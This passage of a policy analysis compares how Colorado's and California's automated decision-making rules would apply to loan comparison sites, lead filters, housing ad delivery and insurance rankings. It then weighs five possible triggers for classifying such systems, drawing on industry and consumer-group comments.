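The department revised the draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the revision adopts Standard 2 and keeps the presumption. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review of substantial information, or of a hard cut-off that it applies consistently. A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 620 could point to that cut-off, since it would have produced the same refusal without the tier. The loan site would have a weaker case for its $2 minimum, because the figure it compares with $2 comes from the model.

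Crenshaw objects that the presumption treats agreement as causation, when a reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. A lender could check this by leaving the tier off some leads. The October draft also treats a person's final rank or score as personal data that she can request. If the rule survives and the borrower's reading is right, Y could see the forecast that removed her loans, though she couldn't make the site change it.

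### Final rules and litigation

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and review by January 1, 2027. He had not issued final rules by the public hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that EPIC, an American privacy organisation, testified at the hearing in favour of stronger rules, and that business groups asked for more time to comply. An assessor should check for a final text before relying on any detail of either draft, especially the choice of Standard 2.

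The law might take effect in January even if the rules are late. Davis Polk describes that start date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the enacted text sets the date without that condition. Enforcement may be lenient at first. According to Crenshaw, the department promised in its letter accompanying the October draft to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

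*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. The suit challenged the 2024 law, which the legislature repealed a month later, so it is unclear how far the suspension protects anyone from the new law. An assessor should check the court docket as well as the rules.

### The same list in California

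California's rules form part of the state's consumer privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that law covers a business only if it meets at least one of three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small comparison site might meet none of these, but even a small lead seller will usually meet the third. Colorado has no size threshold.

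California's rules also exempt some data sets that Colorado's law covers, according to *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), a post on Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for financial lawyers. One exemption is for personal information already subject to the federal financial privacy law, which can include what a borrower tells a mortgage broker.

If the business and its data are in scope, California's rules cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, calls Colorado's threshold significantly lower.

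The loan site easily meets this part of the test, because nobody at the company looks at Y's page. But it probably falls outside California's rules, because a significant decision must result in the "provision or denial" of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. The site neither provides nor denies loans, and Y can still apply to lender A directly. She could argue that an empty page in effect denies her a loan, but that argument is weaker in California than in Colorado, where the statute also mentions "access".

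The final California regulations also exclude advertising to a consumer from the definition of a significant decision. Colorado's exclusion is broader and also covers marketing, product recommendations and search. To use California's exclusion, a site would have to argue that its whole list is advertising. That might work for a page of sponsored offers, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of neutral comparison. The site will seldom need this argument, because the definition's "provision or denial" requirement already protects it.

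If Y could overcome these obstacles, she would get more under California law than under Colorado's. By the time the site collected her information, it would have to tell her how the system works, what part any human plays, and what happens if she opts out. It would then generally have to either let her opt out and have the decision made another way, or let her appeal to a person who could overturn it. If she opted out of a ranked loan list, the site could show her every participating lender in order of interest rate, which would help her more than an explanation sent 30 days later.

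### Six systems under both laws

| System | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Loan list that shows Y no loans | Depends on the reading of the product-recommendation exclusion | Probably outside |
| Lead seller's software that picks a lender | Possibly covered, since it recommends nothing to the borrower | Probably outside |
| Tier that a lender uses to refuse leads automatically | Covered | Covered, unless the data are exempt |
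| Tier that a lender's staff weigh against other data | Presumed covered, but the lender can rebut this | Outside if the staff pass the human-involvement test |
| Housing-ad delivery | Outside, as advertising | Outside, as advertising |
| Motor-insurance comparison ranking | Same question as the loan list | Outside, because the rules do not cover insurance |

Colorado treats insurers subject to its separate insurance law as complying with this one. An independent insurance comparison site doesn't get that treatment, so the exclusion for product recommendations matters as much to it as to a loan site.

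Connecticut's CART Act takes a different approach. According to Mills, it began to impose duties on October 1, 2026. One duty requires employers to disclose whether AI was involved in mass layoffs, in the notices they must give beforehand. That duty depends on an event the company already has to report, and no such event occurs when a ranking system hides a loan.

### When the use of a ranking changes

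Colorado's law can apply to a system that is later put to a new use, because it covers each consequential decision made on or after January 1, 2027, even if the system is older. The August draft defines "deploy" as using a system in a way that materially influences such a decision. A lender that bought Moloney's tiers for follow-up calls would become a deployer the first time it refused someone because of a low tier, even if the software and its description stayed the same.

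The platform that sold the tiers might not owe the lender any documentation, because its duty to document the system applies only if it marketed, configured, contracted or otherwise offered the system for consequential decisions. The lender would then have to explain refusals based on a score it doesn't fully understand. The statute makes allowances for some information that a developer fails to supply, but under the August draft, a lender that can't explain how the score influenced its decision would break the rules. In August the department was still asking who should be responsible when one company runs a system and another relies on it.

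In California, a ranking system can become subject to the rules because staff change how they use it. If a lender's employees keep the authority to disagree with the tier but stop analysing the other information, the lender is making significant decisions without human involvement. Its logs of staff overrides would show roughly when the rules began to apply.

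## Choosing what should trigger a classification

A rule that places duties on some ranking systems needs a trigger, the fact about a system that makes those duties apply. The EU AI Act combines the provider's stated purpose with a list of uses, and Colorado relies mainly on a system's influence over a decision. A rule could also apply when a system's measured effect passes a set limit, or require companies to classify a system again when its use changes.

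### Five triggers on five systems

The results depend on the exact words, so each trigger needs a wording to test:

| Trigger | Wording |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The provider's documents present the system as a way to judge who gets credit, a home or insurance |
| Named list | The system is a comparison site, lead seller or broker for loans, homes or insurance, whatever its provider says it is for |
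| Influence | The output is more than a trivial factor in an action that affects a person's access to credit, housing or insurance |
| Measured effect | The system lowers a group's chance of obtaining a product by at least 3 percentage points, compared with a list of every willing provider in order of cost |
| Reclassification | The company receives evidence that people now use the output, or depend on it, in a new way that settles who gets a product |

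Three of the test systems should carry duties. The first is a loan list that began as a price comparison but is now ranked by commission, which cuts the chance of a loan from 10 percent to 6 percent for people with short credit histories. The second is a lead filter that has discarded forms from unprofitable people since its first day, so no lender hears of them. The third is the system that delivers ads for a new building whose landlord finds all its tenants that way. Half of the people who want a flat there are Black, but only 30 percent of the people who see the ad are.

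The other two systems should not trigger a classification. One ranks motor-insurance quotes on a comparison service and omits some of them, but shows every driver at least five realistic ones. The other recommends films and serves as the control.

In the table, "caught" and "left out" are correct results, and "missed" and "wrongly included" are errors.

| Trigger | Loan list | Lead filter | Housing-ad delivery | Motor-insurance ranking | Film recommender |
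|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Missed | Missed, unless sales material promises screened borrowers | Missed | Left out | Left out |
| Named list | Caught | Caught | Missed | Wrongly included | Left out |
| Influence | Caught, if hiding an offer is an action | Caught | Caught, if the rule does not exempt advertising | Wrongly included | Left out |
| Measured effect | Caught | Caught, if someone follows the discarded people | Missed | Left out | Wrongly included |
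| Reclassification | Caught, but late | Missed | Missed | Left out | Left out |

### The hard cells

Under a stated-purpose trigger, a seller can avoid classification by describing its lead filter as a way to route forms to suitable lenders, until an authority finds a document that describes it differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it unsettled whether authorities may look beyond the provider's description to how people actually use a system. If they may, classification under a stated-purpose rule would depend partly on the system's influence on decisions.

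The named list misses housing ads because a social media platform is not a comparison site, a lead seller or a broker. A drafter could add social media platforms in a few words, but only after somebody had shown the need, as auditors of Facebook began to do in 2019. The list would also miss an AI assistant that recommends loans. Because it covers whole types of system, the list wrongly includes the motor-insurance ranking, and it would also include a loan site that ignored payment and sorted only by cost.

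A trigger based on influence over a decision depends on whose decision counts. On a loan site, the borrower chooses where to apply and the lender chooses whom to approve, so a rule about "decisions" might not cover the site. A rule about "actions" would, because hiding a loan is an action by the site. Colorado's statute uses the word "action" but exempts advertising and product recommendations. This excludes housing ads, but whether it also excludes the site's list of loans is in dispute.

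The same wording also covers the motor-insurance ranking. Under it, leaving an insurer off a driver's page counts the same as leaving a lender off a borrower's page, even if the driver has five other quotes and the borrower has none.

The measured trigger misses the housing ads because a large relative loss can be a small drop in percentage points. Suppose 4,000 people want the 200 flats, and half of them are Black. If the ads reached everyone equally, 100 of the 2,000 Black applicants would get a flat, or 5 percent. Because only 30 percent of the people who see the ads are Black, only 60 Black applicants get one, or 3 percent. Their chance of getting a flat falls by 40 percent, which is only 2 percentage points.

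Conversely, removing a film from a member's home page might cut her chance of watching it from 12 to 4 percent, a drop of 8 points, without doing her serious harm. A trigger based on measured effects therefore needs to be paired with a list of important products. It also needs to define the product. The motor-insurance ranking would not trigger a classification if the product is any policy, but it might if the product is the cheapest policy a driver could get.

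Only a change triggers reclassification, and the lead filter has never changed. In the housing case, circumstances did change when the landlord stopped advertising elsewhere, but the platform may not know that.

### How the threshold and the reference change the result

Under the live ranking, 6 percent of people with short credit histories get a loan. Whether the measured trigger applies depends on what the rule compares that rate with.

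| Reference ranking | Share who would obtain a loan | Access effect | Over a 1-point threshold? | Over a 3-point threshold? | Loses at least a quarter of the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's version of the site | 7% | −1 point | Yes | No | No |
| The site's own lenders in order of cost | 8% | −2 points | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every willing lender in order of cost | 10% | −4 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

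The site's software is the same in every row, so the rule has to specify the baseline for comparison. It also has to name the groups to measure separately, because an average across all visitors would hide a loss that affects only people with short credit histories.

A threshold in percentage points measures how many people lose out, while a proportional threshold measures how close hiding an offer comes to refusing the person. If each person's chance falls from 50 to 46 percent, the drop exceeds the 3-point threshold but removes only 8 percent of that chance. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 percent halves the chance, but only one person in 500 loses out.

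Companies can also adjust their systems to stay just under any fixed threshold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that developers learn to design systems around regulatory categories, for example by splitting or rebranding a high-risk system without reducing its harm. A site that cuts people's chance by 24 percent would fall below a one-quarter threshold and have little reason to improve.

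### Who would do the measuring

The loan site is best placed to measure its access effect because it can run a holdout, but it also has a reason to find no effect. If it tests only 200 people with short credit histories in each group, it has about a two-in-three chance of missing a real fall from 10 to 6 percent. A drafter can remove the incentive to run a small test by requiring the company to show that the loss is below the threshold, instead of requiring the authority to show that it is above. A company whose test was too small to show this would still be covered by the rule.

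Small sites would struggle with that burden. A reliable test of the same fall needs about 1,440 people with short histories. A site with 500 visitors a month, 5 percent of whom have short histories, would need almost five years. A regulator could let small sites that use the same ranking software pool their tests, but the result would not exactly describe any one site.

For housing ads, the platform knows who saw an ad and the landlord knows who signed a lease, so the rule would have to require both to cooperate. An outside reviewer could check the calculation, but should work from the underlying records rather than the company's totals, which Guidehouse used for Meta.

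The influence of scores on staff may also depend on how many of their cases are scored. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive algorithmic risk scores and may follow them more often when they see scores for more of their cases. If loan officers behave the same way, a trial that shows them scores on 5 percent of applications will understate the influence of a system that scores every application. The trial should show each officer scores on all of their applications or on none.

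### The case against wide triggers

In *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), a September letter, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions could cover "a broad range of ordinary business activity". It asked the state to exclude decisions that treat large numbers of people uniformly, such as general pricing. That is a sensible line for marketing, because it would exempt leaflets but still cover a list of loans built from each visitor's credit history.

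Another of the Chamber's requests would harm borrowers much more. It wants the state to treat threshold-based eligibility checks as tools that generally do not influence decisions, and Crenshaw (2026) argued in October that "if-then" cut-offs exercise no discretion of their own. But Redfin's minimum home price was a cut-off, as is the imaginary loan site's $2 minimum, and a simple rule can exclude as many people as a complicated model.

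The Chamber also argues that federal law already covers credit underwriting and routine risk-based pricing, so a state rule would duplicate it. This is a fair point when a lender refuses an application and must explain why, but that requirement does not help a borrower whose application never reached a lender.

Crenshaw says that compliance costs may lead small businesses to give up AI tools or leave Colorado, and that the state has published no estimate of those costs. The September letter doesn't include one either. CCIA, a technology industry group, argues in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) that because each notice of an adverse outcome carries a right to request human review, notices about trivial matters would use up review time that people with serious losses need.

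Rough figures support CCIA's concern but suggest a different remedy. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors a month, 400 of whom see no loan. If one in ten of them asks for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the site spends about seven hours a month on reviews. If the rule also required notices for 6,000 people who saw loans but not the cheapest one, reviews would take more than 100 hours. The workload depends much more on which outcomes require a notice than on whether the site is covered, so a drafter can use a wide trigger with a narrow definition of an adverse outcome.

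CCIA also objects that the influence test gives companies no objective indicators, so some will spend money needlessly and others will break the law by mistake. CTA's *Comments on Colorado ADM Technology Act*, from another technology trade group, asks for clear definitions and examples on behalf of small companies with limited compliance budgets.

Rules based on stated purpose are uncertain too. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems, in which 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent low-risk and 40 percent unclear. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) found that people classifying systems under the AI Act felt more confident when the purpose and context of use were clear. That favours purpose as a trigger, although confidence does not guarantee accuracy. Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems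 as high-risk, industry warns* (2026) reports complaints from business groups in Brussels that the draft guidelines on purpose are also uncertain and too broad.

CCIA, which proposes its own indicators, accepts that narrowing the options a person sees may be material. Its clear case is a program that ranks job applicants when the employer interviews only those at the top. A lead seller's filter narrows borrowers' options in much the same way. But CCIA would also ask whether removing the output would leave the outcome unchanged in "the substantial majority of cases". That test would clear the lender that refuses 95 of 100 low-tier leads when it sees the tier and 85 when it doesn't, since about 90 outcomes stay the same.

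The hardest objection is that a company cannot know in advance how others will use its system or what effect it will have. CCIA asks that developers not lose their exemption because of a customer's independent choice. A drafter can largely accept this by giving different businesses different triggers. Colorado's documentation duties for developers depend on how they market a system, according to FPF, an American privacy think tank. A business that uses the system knows what it does with the output, so the output's influence on decisions is a fair test for that business. Where the trigger is a measured effect, duties can start when the result is available, with no penalty for the period before it.

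### The case for wide triggers

The consumer groups' main submission is *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), by EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns against harmful marketing to children. The groups argue that narrow definitions become loopholes, and that the law should still cover a decision when a human acts only as a "rubber stamp".

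Evidence can often distinguish a reviewer who merely approved the software's output from one who independently agreed with it, which is the case that worries the Chamber. One version of the Colorado Department of Law's August draft would have let a company rebut the presumption of influence by showing that the reviewer recorded a judgment before seeing the output. A lender could have reviewers do this for a sample of applications at little cost.

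The groups also want the law to cover outputs that can significantly change the price of an essential service, and they give driver risk scoring in car insurance as an example. Under that approach, the motor-insurance ranking in the table would be correctly included. Some drivers are harmed because they pay more when a cheaper quote is missing. But a price rule, such as the UK's ban on charging loyal customers more, addresses that harm directly, while duties designed for refusals would mainly give those drivers notices.

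EPIC, CFA and Fairplay would define an adverse outcome as one that the affected consumers perceive as adverse, because a company that chose its own definition could use it to avoid its duties. Their definition works for people who are refused, but not for borrower Y, who never learned that a credit union would have lent to her. For hidden offers, the rule needs an external standard, such as whether a willing lender was missing from the page.

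The groups answer the argument about cost by saying that the law exists to protect consumers and that legislators have already weakened it to help businesses. This explains why companies should bear some burden, but not how much. Their better argument is that without disclosure, a person has to prove that software was involved before she can challenge what it did. Rankings make this problem worse because only the company has the logs, which is also the best reason to make the company do the measuring.

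### Proposals to classify by use or effect

Academic critics of the AI Act tend to support the consumer groups on this point. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the Act for using little empirical evidence and not classifying systems case by case. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's risk classes to an abstract assessment by legislators and the Commission, which leaves providers and deployers to assess part of the concrete risk.

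Some researchers have proposed replacements, but those based on scores and incidents would work poorly for rankings. *CORTEX* (2025) multiplies a system's risk score by a factor for its setting. This factor is 0.80 to 0.90 for uses such as diagnosing patients and 0.50 to 0.65 for internal business tools. A second factor is highest for systems that the AI Act already classes as high-risk. The loan list would score lower because the Act does not class it as high-risk, so the score cannot help a drafter decide whether the Act should do so.

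*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) bases its tiers on how often companies failed to comply with governance rules in recorded AI incidents. It puts discrimination in the top tier, with continuous monitoring and quarterly outside audits. Those requirements are stricter than any the loan list faces now, but people don't file incident reports about loans they were never shown, so the records behind the tiers miss those cases.

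Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, offers a better basis for a duty to reclassify. In his account, a changed system is still legally the same one only if it keeps its function, its documented commitments about how it should work, and the degree to which it meets them.

Suppose the loan site had committed to never hiding a loan from someone with at least a 20 percent chance of approval. If it broke that commitment, it would be a different system and need a new classification, even if its code and description had not changed. If the test were applied strictly, every small drop in accuracy would create a new system unless the provider had allowed for such drops in advance. Ferrario presents the test as a conceptual aid, not a validated procedure. He also recommends that providers describe intended purpose in testable terms, which would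 help under any of the five triggers.

### Combining the triggers

The influence trigger caught all three systems that ought to carry duties, and its one error was to include a ranking that hardly affected access. A measured effect can correct that error if the rule uses it as a way out:

1. A system comes in if its output is more than a trivial factor in an action that affects access to credit, housing or insurance.
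2. A company can take its system out by showing that no group named by the regulator loses a quarter of its chance, compared with a reference ranking that the regulator has set.
3. The company must classify the system again after a listed event, such as a new buyer, a new training label or a higher minimum payment.

The rule would cover the loan list, the lead filter and the housing ads, and would continue to cover them. It would also cover the motor-insurance site at first, but the site could end that without running an experiment, by using its logs to show that every driver received at least five realistic quotes. The rule would never cover the film recommender. Five invented cases are a weak test, so a regulator should try the rule on real systems before adopting it.

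Small sites that cannot measure their effect would still be covered by the classification, so the basic duties have to be ones they can afford, such as posting a notice with a link to a neutral list of lenders. Full audits could wait until a site is large enough to run them.

It should also be easier to move a system to a stricter class than to a looser one. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies this principle to software written by AI agents. A system moves to a stricter tier immediately if its scope expands or monitoring finds an anomaly. It moves to a looser tier only if it has had at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies and a rejection rate below 5 percent, and compliance staff approve. *AI Deployment Authorisation* goes further and would revoke a system's permit as soon as it drifted outside the approved use. That is attractive for a medical device, but it could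 close a loan site that many borrowers still use successfully.

US government records show the effects of making it easy to lower a classification. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compared the lists of AI uses that federal agencies published for 2024 and 2025. Agencies had to answer questions on testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that they classed as high-impact. They gave the least explanation for reclassifications that released them from those questions, and they sometimes put similar uses in different classes.

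Agencies also left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of the deployed uses that stayed in the high-impact class, or 44.9 percent. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of these. A rule for ranking systems could reject a company's application to leave the class if it leaves an answer blank, and require the company to publish its test results before its duties end.
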